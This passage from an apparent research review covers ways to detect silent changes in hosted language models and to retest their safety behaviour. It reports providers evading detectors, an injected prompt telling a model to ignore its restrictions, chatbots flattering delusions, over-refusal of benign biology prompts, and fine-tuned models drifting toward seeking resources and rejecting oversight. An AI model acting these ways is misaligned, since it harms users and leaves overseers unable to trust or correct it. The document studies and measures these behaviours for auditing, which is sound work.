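The researchers also checked 53 live endpoints once a day for 23 days and counted a change only if it lasted at least four days. They found changes on eight endpoints. Together AI's public changelog confirms one of these changes. On 29 January 2026, the company redirected requests for Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 to Ministral-3-14B-Instruct-2512, a different model with about twice as many weights.

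Eight changes in 23 days is about 2.4 per endpoint per year, nearly three times the rate found by log-probability tracking. The endpoints and thresholds differed, and eight changes is a small sample, so this doesn't show that hosts had begun to change models more often.

### What works on the newest models

Neither of these cheap tests works on models such as GPT-6 Astra, where users can't see the token probabilities or set the temperature. Reasoning models are also a problem because the host may hide the reasoning, including the first token. The near-tie method failed for this reason on OpenAI's two gpt-oss models hosted by Amazon.

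Even at ordinary sampling temperatures, a language model asked to pick a random number still tends to favour certain numbers, which differ between models. Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*, used this tendency to build a test with five prompts, each asking for a choice from a short list such as letters, numbers or colours. They send each prompt 50 times and use a chi-squared test to compare the counts with 1,000 stored answers from the official service.

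They then combine the five p-values with a formula that gives the small ones most of the weight. Suppose one prompt gives a p-value of 0.0005 and the other four give 0.5. The formula gives 0.0025, which is strong evidence of a difference, while a simple average would be about 0.4 and show nothing unusual. The weighting helps because many prompts don't distinguish a particular pair of models.

Miao and colleagues designed a test to catch resellers that substitute one model for another. They tried it on all 240 ordered pairs of 16 current models, including GPT-6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5. Even the hardest pair to tell apart gave an average p-value of about 0.005. The test also distinguished closely related models, such as GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3. One check of 250 requests cost between $0.003 and $0.048 for the four models whose costs they analysed. It is unknown whether the test can detect a small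 update to the same model.

A model's factual knowledge, like its habits, can be used to detect a change in the served model. *KBF* (2026) describes a test that uses factual questions at the edge of a model's knowledge, including some that the model consistently gets wrong in the same way. The test detected all 155 substitutions in a trial and raised no false alarms in 16 comparisons of a model with itself.

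Another approach is to examine the style of longer texts. In *You've Changed*, Dima, Foulds and colleagues (2025) had models write fictional reviews, news stories and tweets, and measured features such as word count, emotional tone and how predictable the text was to an older model, GPT-2. They compared each feature's values in the old and new texts with the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which finds the largest gap between two cumulative distributions. For example, if 60% of the old texts have fewer than 200 words but only 45% of the new ones do, the gap at 200 words is 15 percentage points.

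With 22,000 texts in each sample, they could detect when the share of texts from a second model rose by four percentage points, but not by one. Generating that many texts would cost about $28 to $75 at the prices above, so this is a poor choice for a dedicated daily test. A company whose product already writes thousands of similar texts could measure those for almost nothing. It would have to check that its customers' requests hadn't changed, since a busy holiday season might alter the tone of hotel reviews as much as a new model would.

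### Providers that recognise the test

A provider that recognises the test requests can evade detection by sending them to the original model and everything else to a cheaper one. The letter "x" arriving every hour is easy to recognise, and so is any fixed set of prompts. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) describes this evasion and a simpler one, in which the provider substitutes another model for a random share of all requests. If that share is 10%, the average difference in the answers is a tenth of what full substitution would produce, and detecting it takes about a hundred times as many answers.

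Resellers have the clearest motive to substitute models, because they charge for an expensive model and can save money by serving a cheap one. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) reports an audit of 17 unofficial resellers that found signs of substitution at some endpoints, and the test in *KBF* flagged 7 of 28 live endpoints. A provider could also defeat a detector unintentionally. In 2024 Fireworks AI disclosed that it used semantic caching, which reuses a stored answer when a similar request comes in. A detector that received stored answers could keep reporting no change after the model had been replaced.

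Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, make their requests harder to recognise as tests by sending each prompt only once and taking the prompts from real conversations with ChatGPT. The test requires a local copy of the model, so it works only for models with public weights.

For each of 100 prompts, the researchers collect 100 answers from a local copy of the model and one from the provider. They score each answer by how far down the local model's list of likely next tokens its tokens tend to fall, then rank the provider's answer among the 100 local ones. If the models are the same, the provider's answer is equally likely to land at any rank, so the ranks across the 100 prompts should be evenly spread. If the provider's version chooses unlikely tokens too often, its ranks cluster at one end. The standard Cramér–von Mises test measures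 how uneven the spread is.

Zhu and colleagues simulated a provider that answered some share of requests with a different version of the model, and averaged each test's power over every share from none to all. For a 4-bit version of Gemma 2 9B, average power was 0.39 for the rank-based test and 0.21 for the MMD test. For the 8-bit version, both averaged about 0.05, which is what a test with a 5% false-alarm rate would average if it detected nothing. The rank-based test averaged 0.86 to 0.90 when the provider secretly added a system prompt that told the model to ignore its restrictions.

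Even though the test uses natural prompts, a provider that knows the method might still evade it by rerouting the prompts most likely to produce unusual ranks. The researchers did not try the test against such a provider. With the near-tie method, each tester can use different prompts, so a provider cannot rely on one public list. But a stream of one-token requests at temperature zero would still look odd.

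### The methods compared

The table also includes Stability Monitor, a system from *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (Leshin, Shah and colleagues, 2026). It sends 800 short requests every few hours and converts each answer into a list of numbers that represents the answer's meaning. It then compares the old and new lists using a distance closely related to MMD.

| Method | Access needed | One check | Smallest change detected in trials | False alarms | Results on live services |
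|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMD with a string kernel | text | 250 answers, about $0.16 | often 4-bit rounding, rarely 16-bit | 4% to 7% | 11 of 31 endpoints differed from Meta's weights |
| Log-probability tracking | log-probabilities | 10 tokens, about $0.00016 | one fine-tuning step | depend on the threshold; live rate unknown | 37 suspected changes on 189 endpoints |
| Near-tie prompts | text, low temperature | 15 tokens, about $0.00025 | one fine-tuning step | about 0.1% if ties are even and independent | 8 of 53 endpoints changed in 23 days |
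| Finite-choice prompts | text | 250 short answers, $0.003 to $0.048 | replacement by a closely related model | 5% intended | controlled trials only |
| Rank-based test | text, plus the public weights | 100 short answers, plus 10,000 generated locally | 4-bit rounding | 6% to 9% on another type of chip | 2 of 4 endpoints clearly differed |
| Text features | text | 22,000 texts, about $28 to $75 | a 4-point shift in a mixture of two models | none in 5 comparisons | controlled trials only |
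| Stability Monitor | text | 800 short answers | temperature lowered from 0.7 to 0.6, after 18 checks | none reported in trials | one change that the host confirmed |

The columns come from different trials, so a small difference between two rows means little. Only the first three methods have results on the same benchmark, TinyChange.

If an endpoint returns log-probabilities, tracking them is the obvious choice. If it doesn't, but the tester can still set a low temperature, near-tie prompts are the best substitute. Finite-choice prompts look most promising for models that allow neither. The MMD test remains useful despite its cost because a tester can run it on full answers to their own prompts, which a one-token test ignores.

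### Changes that do no harm

A change detector responds to any difference in the output, and many differences don't matter to users. In December 2025 Stability Monitor flagged a change at the hosting company Parasail, whose staff confirmed that they had moved to another hardware provider after a machine failed. The output could have changed because the new chips rounded slightly differently, even if the weights were the same.

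Formatting can have the same effect. When Zhu and colleagues tested Mistral 7B as served by Hugging Face, the MMD test rejected it every time, while the rank-based test rejected it in only 19% of trials. The service was leaving out the space at the start of each answer, which shifted every later character by one position. After the researchers put the space back, the MMD test's rejection rate fell to 21%. One change that Chauvin and colleagues found at the host Chutes altered how the tokens looked but not their probabilities. The host had probably made a superficial change to the tokenizer, which converts between text and tokens.

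Some alarms can come from the date in the prompt. Hosts wrap each request in a chat template, which is text that marks where the user's message begins and ends. The standard template for Llama 3.1 includes the current date. According to Gao and colleagues, Together AI did not use this template in the summer of 2024 but had adopted it by October. A sensitive test would probably have detected the switch, and from then on its prompt would have changed slightly every day.

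Miao and colleagues found that overriding a model's configuration, such as its system prompt or sampling settings, could make their test flag an unchanged model as different. Some models were much more sensitive to this than others. The test might therefore fail to distinguish a reseller that adds a harmless instruction from one that substitutes a cheaper model.

The size of the measured difference is only a rough guide to its importance. When Gao and colleagues compared pairs of endpoints on programming problems, the MMD accounted for about 39% of the variation in how much their accuracy differed. Two endpoints could have a large MMD and equally low accuracy, for instance if one wrote incorrect programs and the other wrote nonsense. The ranking of services by stability can also depend on the measure. *Ventor-QTest* (2026) describes one measure for differences within a single test window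 and another for extreme drift between runs, and finds that they can rank the same services differently.

Some services vary so much that an alarm is only weak evidence of a change in the model. In November 2025, nearly every check of Kimi K2 on the host DeepInfra raised an alarm, while checks of the service run by the model's developer, Moonshot, raised none. DeepInfra may have been sending requests to several kinds of machine, in which case differences between two checks would mostly have reflected which machines handled the requests.

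### Using a cheap detector to trigger a full evaluation

Chauvin and colleagues suggest running the cheap test often and investigating further only when it raises an alarm. They did not run a full evaluation after any of their 37 alarms, so nobody knows how many of those changes mattered to users. The approach should still save money. An evaluation large enough to detect a 3-point fall in MarginLab's pass rate would cost $9,000 to $13,000. If an endpoint changes about once a year, the tester needs one evaluation for the baseline and another after the alarm. Together they would cost $18,000 to $26,000 in the first year, about half the cost of running 50 tasks every day.

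It could work as follows:

1. Run the full evaluation once and save all the answers. This has to happen before any alarm, because the old version may no longer be available afterwards.
2. Run the cheap detector every hour.
3. After an alarm, repeat the check with new requests. If the difference has gone, record a temporary disturbance. If it remains, look for an announcement and test the same model through another host.
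4. Run the MMD test on answers to prompts from the tester's own work, at a cost of perhaps a dollar.
5. If those answers have changed too, or the work is too important to rely on a test with limited power, repeat the full evaluation and compare it with the saved answers item by item.
6. Collect a new baseline for the detector. The near-tie method also needs new prompts, because the old ties may have gone.

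The alarm threshold has to be strict, because a test with a 5% false alarm rate that runs every hour would raise about 440 false alarms a year. As with daily pass rates, the method must correct for repeated testing. In *Who Drifted* (2026), an uncorrected test raised false alarms on 67% to 75% of data streams in which nothing had changed. Stability Monitor corrects for this by adding up evidence over successive checks and declaring a change only when the total passes a fixed limit.

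How strict the alarm threshold should be depends on what an alarm triggers. A weekly false alarm costs almost nothing if it leads only to another ten one-token requests, but even one a year is expensive if it leads directly to a $10,000 evaluation. Inexpensive checks between the first test and the full evaluation let the tester keep the first test sensitive without paying for many unnecessary evaluations.

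A tester should still run the full evaluation occasionally, even without an alarm, because one-token tests can miss serious changes. For example, a provider could shorten answers at busy times without affecting their first token. Faults that affect few requests are also hard to catch. When Anthropic was misrouting 0.8% of Claude Sonnet 4 requests in August 2025, an hourly test would have reached the wrong servers about once every five days, and the 23 or so normal results from the same day would have diluted the abnormal one.

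## Refusals and harmful answers retested across releases

To find out whether a model has become more willing to help someone plan a crime, testers have to send each version the same sensitive requests and judge the answers, because a change detector can't show this. Research teams that have run such tests found some large changes, but the causes are often unclear.

### Three versions of Claude Opus on 141 biology prompts

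Weidener, Brkić and colleagues (2026), in *RefusalBench*, asked 19 models for help with protein design. Their 141 prompts form 47 sets of three. The prompts in each set ask for the same kind of work and differ mainly in the protein involved. The benign prompt names a human protein. The borderline one names a protein from a dangerous microbe, such as the bacterium that causes tuberculosis. The dual-use one names a toxin or a protein from an organism under strict US controls.

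In May 2026 the researchers sent each prompt to each model five times, with the same system prompt and temperature, and had three AI judges classify the answers. The models included three successive versions of Claude Opus. The table shows how often each one refused.

| Prompts | Opus 4.5 | Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benign | 32.9% | 33.3% | 76.6% |
| Borderline | 91.9% | 91.5% | 96.2% |
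| Dual-use | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| All | 75.0% | 75.0% | 90.9% |

Opus 4.5 and 4.6 gave the same majority result over five attempts on each of the 141 prompts. Opus 4.7 refused 23 prompts that Opus 4.6 had answered and answered none that Opus 4.6 had refused. Of those 23 prompts, 21 were benign, so refusals of benign prompts rose from 15 of 47 to 36 of 47.

McNemar's test shows whether chance could explain a difference like this. Like the earlier paired comparison of coding tasks, it counts only the pairs in which the two versions differ and checks whether they split about evenly. With b pairs in which only the newer version refused and c in which only the older one did, the test statistic is

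(|b − c| − 1)² / (b + c)

A value above 3.84 is significant at the 5% level. The 1 is a small correction for the fact that counts are whole numbers.

The researchers could match 703 attempts across the three versions. Opus 4.5 and 4.6 disagreed on 6 of them, split 3 to 3, which gives a value of 0.17. Opus 4.6 and 4.7 disagreed on 113, split 112 to 1, which gives 107. A low value alone does not show that two versions are alike, because a very small test could also produce a 3–3 split. The low number of disagreements between Opus 4.5 and 4.6 across 703 attempts is better evidence.

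Nearly all of the 113 disagreements between Opus 4.6 and 4.7 must be repeated attempts at the same 23 prompts, so they are not independent. Counting each prompt once is safer, and gives 23 prompts that differ in one direction and 0 in the other. If both directions were equally likely, the chance of all 23 going the same way would be about 1 in 4 million, so the conclusion holds.

### The model or the filter

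Weidener and colleagues attribute the refusals to Anthropic's whole "access path", which includes any filters around the model. On a separate set of 15 requests that any careful model should refuse, every refusal from the Anthropic models was a filtered response instead of text written by the model.

The close agreement between models also suggests that a filter produced the refusals. Opus 4.5 and 4.6 refused exactly the same prompts, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused 32.3% of benign attempts, almost the same share. Models with different weights would be unlikely to agree so closely if the refusals came from the models themselves, but a shared classifier would explain the agreement. The jump at Opus 4.7 could then come from a stricter filter for that model. Anthropic says it can change its classifiers without changing a model's ID, so Opus 4.7 might refuse more or fewer of these prompts on another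 date.

The paper also reports that 99.8% of the Anthropic refusals carry the same reason code, "safety policy". Filtered responses bypassed the judges and received that code automatically, so this is weaker evidence than it looks. It would be more useful to count how many of the 23 new refusals came from the filter and how many from the model.

### Harm ratings for eight multimodal models

Ford, Van Doren and Dix (2026), in *Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs*, compared four models that accept images with four successors. They used 726 prompts that professional testers had written to provoke harmful answers about illegal activity, disinformation and unethical behaviour. Half the prompts included an image. Annotators who didn't know which model had written each answer gave 82,256 ratings on a scale from 1 ("not at all harmful") to 5 ("extremely harmful").

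The table shows the attack success rate, the share of prompts that drew a harmful answer.

| Older and newer model | Prompts with an image | Text-only prompts |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, GPT-5 | 6.7% to 27.4% | 4.3% to 26.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5, Sonnet 4.5 | under 3% to about 19% | under 3% to about 20% |
| Pixtral 12B, Pixtral Large | 72% to 50% | 63% to 60% |
| Qwen VL Plus, Qwen Omni | 36% to 35% | 32% to 34% |

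The size of these changes is uncertain because the paper's figures conflict. Its summary gives an overall rise of 8% for the GPT models, with a 4% fall on text-only prompts, but the separate rates show rises of more than 20 points on both kinds of prompt. In both sets of figures, attacks succeeded more often against the newer GPT and Claude models and less often against the newer Pixtral model. Pixtral Large is a separate, bigger product than Pixtral 12B, so comparing them doesn't show the effect of an update.

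Annotators gave refusals a harmfulness rating of 1, the same as a harmless answer, so a model's average rating depends partly on how often it refuses. Suppose an old version refuses 80 of 100 prompts and its other 20 answers average 3. Its overall average is 1.4. If the new version refuses only 40 and its other 60 answers average 2, its overall average rises to 1.6, even though its answers are less harmful on average when it doesn't refuse. The overall average can also fall while those answers become more harmful, and a developer could lower it just by making the model refuse more.

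The newer GPT and Claude models refused much less often than their predecessors. This can't fully explain their higher attack success rates, because replacing a refusal with a harmless answer would leave the rate unchanged, so some of the new answers must have been harmful. Ford and colleagues did not analyse refusals as a separate outcome. The number of annotators also fell from 17 to 12 between the two phases, which may have affected the ratings.

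### ChatGPT-5 in August and October 2025

Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, studied whether a chatbot gradually encourages a user's delusions, a danger that single questions can't reveal. In each 20-turn conversation, another AI model, Kimi K2, played a trusting user who opened with a message on a topic such as hidden signs in everyday noise or secrecy around vaccine contracts. Graders looked for positive behaviours, such as pushing back or suggesting outside help, and negative ones, such as flattery or treating a delusion as true. They weighted each instance from 1 to 3 by strength.

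The team tested GPT-5 through the API in early October 2025 and compared the results with SpiralBench's run from mid-August, soon after the model's release. The team had based its own test on SpiralBench, and the comparison used the 14 opening messages that both runs shared. Both runs used gpt-5-chat-latest, an alias for whichever GPT-5 snapshot ChatGPT was using at the time.

Negative behaviour outweighed positive behaviour by about ten to one in August, but positive behaviour outweighed negative in October. Kirgis and colleagues describe the October imbalance as similarly large, based on grading by GPT-5. Their human graders found a smaller imbalance of about 2.6 to one, with average scores per turn of 5.05 for positive behaviour and 1.95 for negative.

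GPT-4o served as a control. It scored about the same in both months, which suggests that GPT-5's reversal didn't come from a change in the simulated user or the grading, since either would probably have affected both models. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, which deliberately induces drift in open models, points out that this study and similar ones don't state how small a change they could detect. That matters little for a reversal as large as GPT-5's, but it leaves unclear how much GPT-4o could have changed without the study detecting it.

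The reversal also may not match what ChatGPT's users experienced. OpenAI provided these aliases to give developers access to the models in ChatGPT, but in October GPT-4o's negative score was 12.7 through the API and 7.4 in the chat application. It also suggested outside help about 40 times as often in the application as through the API. Nobody ran the August test in the application, so the size of any change there is unknown.

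Kirgis and colleagues conclude that safety benchmarking is "practically for naught" if the deployed model can differ the next day. This overstates the problem, since their own results for GPT-4o hardly changed in two months, and the August result for GPT-5 remains valid if cited with its date.

### Changes under a pinned model ID

Providers are expected to move aliases, but Huang found changed behaviour under a fixed ID, in a supplement to the study of moral dilemmas. Huang tested Claude Sonnet 4.6 twice, seven weeks apart, and compared three measures:

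- **Order of the options.** The model tended to favour the option printed last. This effect fell by about half, from −0.176 to −0.091, on a scale where the largest possible effect is 1.
- **"Approve" or "oppose".** The effect of swapping these verbs in the question stayed at −0.273.
- **Reasoning.** At the low effort setting, the reasoning that the model wrote before answering fell from 279 characters to none.

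If the model's answers had simply become more random, the first two effects should both have weakened. A single bias score combining them would have shown a smaller change and would not have shown that only one effect had changed.

Huang also sent identical prompts to other models on two occasions to show how much results vary without any known change. Claude Haiku 4.5 gave the same answer 97.5% of the time after four weeks, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so 98.8% of the time after two weeks. Their average moral stance moved by at most 0.007. The shift in Sonnet 4.6's order effect was about 12 times as large, although it is a different measure on a different model. GPT-5.6 Luna changed 14% of its answers within two weeks, but its average stance moved by only 0.001.

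Huang attributes the change in Sonnet 4.6 to the serving side because the model ID had stayed the same, but did not find the mechanism. This is an inference by elimination, and it relies on Anthropic's promise to keep the weights behind an ID fixed. The best clue is that the model's reasoning was missing, since software outside the weights can affect how much a model reasons.

A tester also has to rule out changes in the program that sends the requests. Huang intercepted the traffic of command-line tools and found that Anthropic's tool added about 500 characters of its own instructions and reminders to each request, even at its minimum settings. An update to that text could look like a change in the model, so Huang compared Sonnet 4.6 with itself through the same channel.

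*A Diagnostic Framework and Multi-Evaluator Audit of Evaluator-Driven Preference Dynamics* (2026) reports a more dramatic but less convincing change. In its experiment, AI agents adapt to the preferences of an evaluator, the dated snapshot gpt-4o-2024-08-06. The measured effect averaged 1.176 over eight runs in May 2026 and was exactly zero in all eight runs in June. The paper calls an unannounced update the only plausible explanation and argues that eight runs are enough for an effect this large.

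Eight runs are enough to rule out chance, but not a fault in the experiment. If a measure drops to exactly zero every time, the software may no longer have been able to read the evaluator's answers, perhaps because their format had changed slightly. Comparing the raw answers from May and June would quickly check this.

### Release, alias or serving layer

These designs differ in which causes they leave open.

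| Study | What the tester compared | Possible causes of a difference |
|---|---|---|
| Weidener and colleagues | three model IDs in the same month | new weights, or the filters and settings for each model |
| Ford and colleagues | older and newer models in two phases | the new model, its filters, other serving changes, or different annotators |
| Kirgis and colleagues | one alias, two months apart | a new snapshot behind the alias, or a serving change |
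| Huang | one pinned ID, seven weeks apart | a serving change, if the weights stayed fixed |

A tester can separate the effect of a release from that of a later serving change by running both the old and the new snapshot on both dates. Suppose Opus 4.6 refuses 15 benign prompts in May and 25 in November, while Opus 4.7 refuses 36 and then 46. The ten extra refusals in each model point to something they share, such as a filter, and the difference of 21 between the models came with the release. The same approach works for an alias if the provider also offers dated snapshots. If the alias's refusals change and the old snapshot's don't, the provider has probably pointed the alias to a different snapshot.

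Testing both the old and new versions on each date costs twice as much as testing one, and it has to start before the provider retires the old snapshot. It also can't show whether a change comes from the new weights or from a filter that the provider applies only to the new model. To distinguish them, the tester needs either an API that clearly marks filtered responses or another host that serves the same model without the filter.

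### When more refusals don't mean more safety

The overall refusal rate of the Opus models rose from 75% to 90.9%, but most of the rise came from refusals of benign prompts, so it is not good evidence of improved safety. All three versions refused every dual-use prompt, and the rest of the rise came from the remaining group of prompts.

Weidener and colleagues therefore also report Youden's J, which is the refusal rate on dual-use prompts minus the refusal rate on benign ones. A model that refuses everything or nothing scores 0. Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 both refused 100% of dual-use prompts, but Opus 4.6 refused 33.3% of benign ones and scored 0.667, while Opus 4.7 refused 76.6% and scored 0.234. Among the other models, Kimi K2.6 refused 94.6% of all attempts and scored 0.038, while Grok 4.20 refused 46.3% and had the highest score, 0.787.

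J has its own weakness, because it counts every refusal of a dual-use prompt as correct. These prompts describe plausible research, and a scientist developing a treatment for a toxin might have good reason to send one. The researchers call the change in Opus 4.7 a regression and say it did not improve safety. The evidence for a regression on benign protein design is strong. But the older versions already scored 100% on dangerous requests, so the test could not have shown an improvement in recognising them. The benchmark also did not include disguised dangerous requests, which Opus 4.7 may or may not be better at catching.

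Refusal rates also do not show how many answers give partial help. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview refused 17% of dual-use attempts and gave partial help in another 64%. If an update replaced refusals with partial answers, the refusal rate would fall, and someone would have to read the answers to see whether they left out the dangerous details.

In long conversations, an average can also hide when the helpful behaviour occurs. In the chat application, GPT-4o and ChatGPT-5 suggested outside help about equally often. GPT-4o did so mostly near the start, peaking at the fourth turn, whereas ChatGPT-5 did so more often as the conversation went on and the simulated user persisted. ChatGPT-5's pattern is probably safer, but the two models have almost the same score. A high score can also be misleading. In one conversation, the simulated user reported calling a crisis line, riding in an ambulance and arriving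 at the hospital, apparently while typing throughout, and ChatGPT-5 responded positively without questioning the story.

The newer GPT and Claude models in the multimodal study refused less and gave more harmful answers. Ford and colleagues could learn more about that change from their existing data, because their annotators marked which of the lowest-rated responses were refusals. They could compare harmfulness on only the prompts that both versions of a model answered, and separately count the harmful answers that replaced refusals.

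## A calibrated test for drift in safety-related behaviour

Retests of safety behaviour rarely include an estimate of the smallest change they could have detected. A study Kaplan published in October 2026 provides one. Kaplan fine-tuned two open models on known amounts of harmful data, then measured how well a fixed set of questions could distinguish the resulting versions. The method comes from *A Calibrated Instrument for Measuring How Inference Optimizations Affect Output Quality* (Kaplan, 2026), which measured how much making a model cheaper to run worsens its answers.

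### Thirty questions in six wordings

The basic unit of the test is a stem, a single question about how the model would behave. A stem might be about whether a model that has finished copying some files would give up the administrator access it no longer needs. Another AI model wrote six paraphrases of each stem.

Thirty stems test for self-interest by checking whether the model turns down resources, access or influence beyond what its task requires. Another thirty test whether it accepts that its operator may stop or modify it. Kaplan added 35 harmful requests from HarmBench, a public benchmark, each in a single wording.

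An AI judge, Llama-3.3-70B, sorts the answers into categories. An answer about self-interest counts as aligned only if it clearly refuses the extra resource, and an answer about oversight only if it accepts oversight unconditionally, so hedged answers count as not aligned. Kaplan measures drift as the percentage-point difference in the share of aligned answers between two versions.

A model that answers one paraphrase of a question badly will often answer the others badly too, so six paraphrases are not six independent pieces of evidence. To estimate the uncertainty, Kaplan therefore draws 30 stems at random from the original 30, allowing repeats and keeping all the paraphrases of each stem together, and recalculates the drift. After 10,000 repetitions, the middle 95% of the results form the interval. In one comparison, the correlation between paraphrases tripled the variance, so the 180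 questions gave only about as much information as 60 independent ones, and an interval that ignored the correlation would have been far too narrow.

Kaplan also reports each topic separately. In a preliminary run covering seven kinds of behaviour, the overall score of a model trained only on harmful answers fell by 2.6 points, which was within the noise, but its score on self-interest fell by about 18 points. Because Kaplan chose self-interest and oversight after seeing these results, the main study used newly written stems for both.

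### Two samples from one model

Every version answered every question twice. Both sets of answers come from the same model, so the expected difference between their scores is zero, however biased the judge is. Kaplan ran this null test on 40 combinations of model and settings. The two self-interest scores typically differed by about 3 points, and the 95% interval excluded zero in 2 of the 40 cases, the number expected by chance.

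Passing a null test doesn't make a test useful. A judge that labelled every answer "aligned" would pass perfectly and never detect anything.

The test also accounts only for noise between samples on the same server. When Kaplan ran the unmodified Qwen model on different rented servers, its score varied by up to about 3 points. People who test a hosted model can't choose the server, and a null test with both samples collected at once may underestimate how much an unchanged service varies from day to day. Occasional null tests on several dates would help, though a single odd date wouldn't prove a change.

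### Known doses of harmful advice

To check whether the test detects real drift, Kaplan used a published set of 6,000 medical questions, each with a correct answer and a subtly harmful one. The answers in the training sets for Qwen3.5-9B ranged from all correct to all harmful. Only the share of harmful answers changed, while the questions and the amount of training stayed the same.

The baseline was the version trained on correct answers, because fine-tuning can change a model even when the data is harmless. With reasoning off, that version's refusal rate on harmful requests was 31 points lower than the original Qwen's. If the original had been the baseline, the measured effect of the harmful training data would have included damage that any medical fine-tuning might have done.

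Kaplan then divided the noise between the judge and the model. The judge gave the same label 98.5% of the time when it scored 600 answers twice, and in six comparisons it accounted for 2% to 16% of the variation. The tested models' randomness accounted for 73% to 96%. Where the judge's share is 7%, a perfectly consistent judge would narrow the interval by less than 4%, while doubling the number of stems would narrow it by about 29%. Adding new stems also helps more than collecting more answers to the old ones, because extra answers can't average out real differences between stems.

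The table gives the smallest shift, in percentage points, that the test would detect 80% of the time.

| Comparison | Self-interest | Oversight | Harmful requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, reasoning on, 75% harmful against 0% | 3.2 | 5.7 | 14.7 |
| Qwen, reasoning off, 25% harmful against 0% | 8.0 | 8.7 | 21.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, 0% harmful against the original | 10.8 | 11.3 | 19.6 |

The test is most sensitive for Qwen with reasoning on, whose self-interest answers vary little because about 95% of them are aligned. Detecting a 5-point shift in the noisier models would take 50 to 140 stems. The harmful-request part is much less sensitive. By the same calculation, detecting a 5-point shift would take about 300 requests for Qwen with reasoning on and about 660 with it off, whereas Kaplan used 35.

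### "No significant change" and "unchanged"

In Kaplan's results with reasoning off, the 25% harmful version of Qwen scored 4.7 points lower on self-interest than the 0% version. With reasoning on, the 75% harmful version scored 1.2 points lower. Neither difference was significant, so the two results would look the same in a report that gave only their significance.

For the 25% version, the 90% interval runs from −9.2 to +0.3, so the data are compatible with both no change and a fall of 9 points. For the 75% version, it runs from −2.9 to +0.9, which rules out a large fall under those test conditions.

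An equivalence test formalises this distinction. The tester decides how large a change would matter, say 5 points in either direction, and declares the versions equivalent only if the whole 90% confidence interval lies inside that range. The interval is 90% rather than 95% because the method tests for a rise and a fall separately, each with a 5% risk of error. The 75% version with reasoning on passes this test, and the 25% version with reasoning off fails it.

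The 25% version had probably drifted. It gave harmful answers to 8% of medical questions outside its training data, compared with none for the 0% version, and its self-interest score fits a steady decline at higher doses. A tester who took the non-significant result to mean no drift would have passed a damaged model.

Kaplan's own bounds have two weaknesses. Kaplan used the 5-point limit for planning but, unlike the September study, did not formally fix its limit before the measurements. The 75% comparison also used different servers, and adding their 3 points of variation to the bound of 2.9 would take it just over the limit. Tighter bounds also need many more prompts. In the September study, 220 prompts gave an interval of about ±0.11 on a seven-point quality scale, and Kaplan calculates that ±0.05 would take about 1,100.

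### Drift that appeared when reasoning was off

The table shows self-interest drift from each model's 0% version, with 95% intervals where the paper gives them. The last column measures Qwen's internal state, as explained below.

| Harmful share of training data | Qwen, reasoning on | Qwen, reasoning off | Llama | Qwen's internal shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.0 (−2.3 to +2.6) | −4.7 | not tested | 20% |
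| 50% | −0.9 (−3.3 to +1.5) | −15.0 | not tested | 49% |
| 75% | −1.2 (−3.2 to +1.4) | −30.4 (−39.7 to −21.2) | −18.6 (−26.4 to −10.0) | 71% |
| 90% | −8.7 (−13.6 to −4.2) | −36.1 | −26.5 | 94% |
| 100% | −12.1 (−16.5 to −7.9) | −42.9 (−53.5 to −31.7) | −30.6 | 100% |

With reasoning on, Qwen seemed to resist the harmful training until harmful examples made up 90% of the data, but with reasoning off, the behaviour of the same weights drifted steadily as that share rose. The medical answers showed the same pattern. When 75% of the training data was harmful, the model gave harmful advice on 2% of new medical questions with reasoning on and 42% with it off.

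The size of the hidden drift is less certain than its existence. In three runs with reasoning off, Kaplan measured falls of 30, 21 and 23 points for the 75% version. That version also showed a fall of about 4 points with reasoning on, in a later experiment that cut the reasoning off after 4,096 tokens and made the model answer. In the main experiments, Kaplan had instead discarded any attempt in which the model used up its token limit without answering, and asked again.

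Just 256 tokens of reasoning, a paragraph or two, reduced the 75% version's drift from 21 points to 5, even though the model had not finished reasoning in most cases. This fits *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?* (2026), which found that a short opening stretch of reasoning largely determines whether a model refuses or complies.

Kaplan scored the reasoning as well as the answers to check whether the model was planning something bad and then writing an innocent answer, and found misaligned reasoning before an aligned answer in only 6 of 349 cases. A more likely explanation for the aligned answers after reasoning is that the training examples contained no reasoning, so they mainly changed how the model answers directly. Even 256 tokens of meaningless filler seemed to remove some of the drift, though Kaplan is less sure of this. Reasoning may also allow the developer's original safety training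 to take effect. Fine-tuning on harmful examples that include reasoning would help separate these explanations, but nobody seems to have run that experiment with a range of doses.

Turning on reasoning can make a model less safe. In *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (2026), it raised the share of unsafe answers in all four sizes of Qwen3 tested, in one case from 31.7% to 40.8%. *When Thinking Backfires* (2025) reports a much larger increase for Qwen3-32B on HarmBench, from 4.5% to 30.2%. In *TrustMI* (2026), directly altering Qwen3.5-9B's activations led to more harmful actions, and the increase persisted with reasoning on, so reasoning doesn't conceal every change in that model. Whether reasoning increases or reduces unsafe behaviour evidently depends on the model and on what changed it, so testers can't assume that either setting is the cautious one.

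### Llama and the internal readings

Llama 3.1 8B, which has no reasoning phase, drifted in its answers much as Qwen did with reasoning off. Fine-tuning on risky financial advice also lowered its self-interest score, by 41 points, so the effect is not limited to medicine. For Qwen with reasoning on, the financial effect was only 6 points and disappeared when Kaplan excluded answers that took no clear position.

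Kaplan also read the models' activations, the numbers a model computes internally as it processes a prompt. Published software finds a direction in those numbers that separates answers showing a trait, such as power-seeking, from answers that don't. The tester measures how far fine-tuning has moved the model along that direction. At 75% harmful, Qwen had moved 71% of the way to the fully harmful version, and its self-interest drift with reasoning off had also reached 71% of its full size. The match was looser for Llama, whose activations had moved 94% of the way when its behaviour had moved about 61%.

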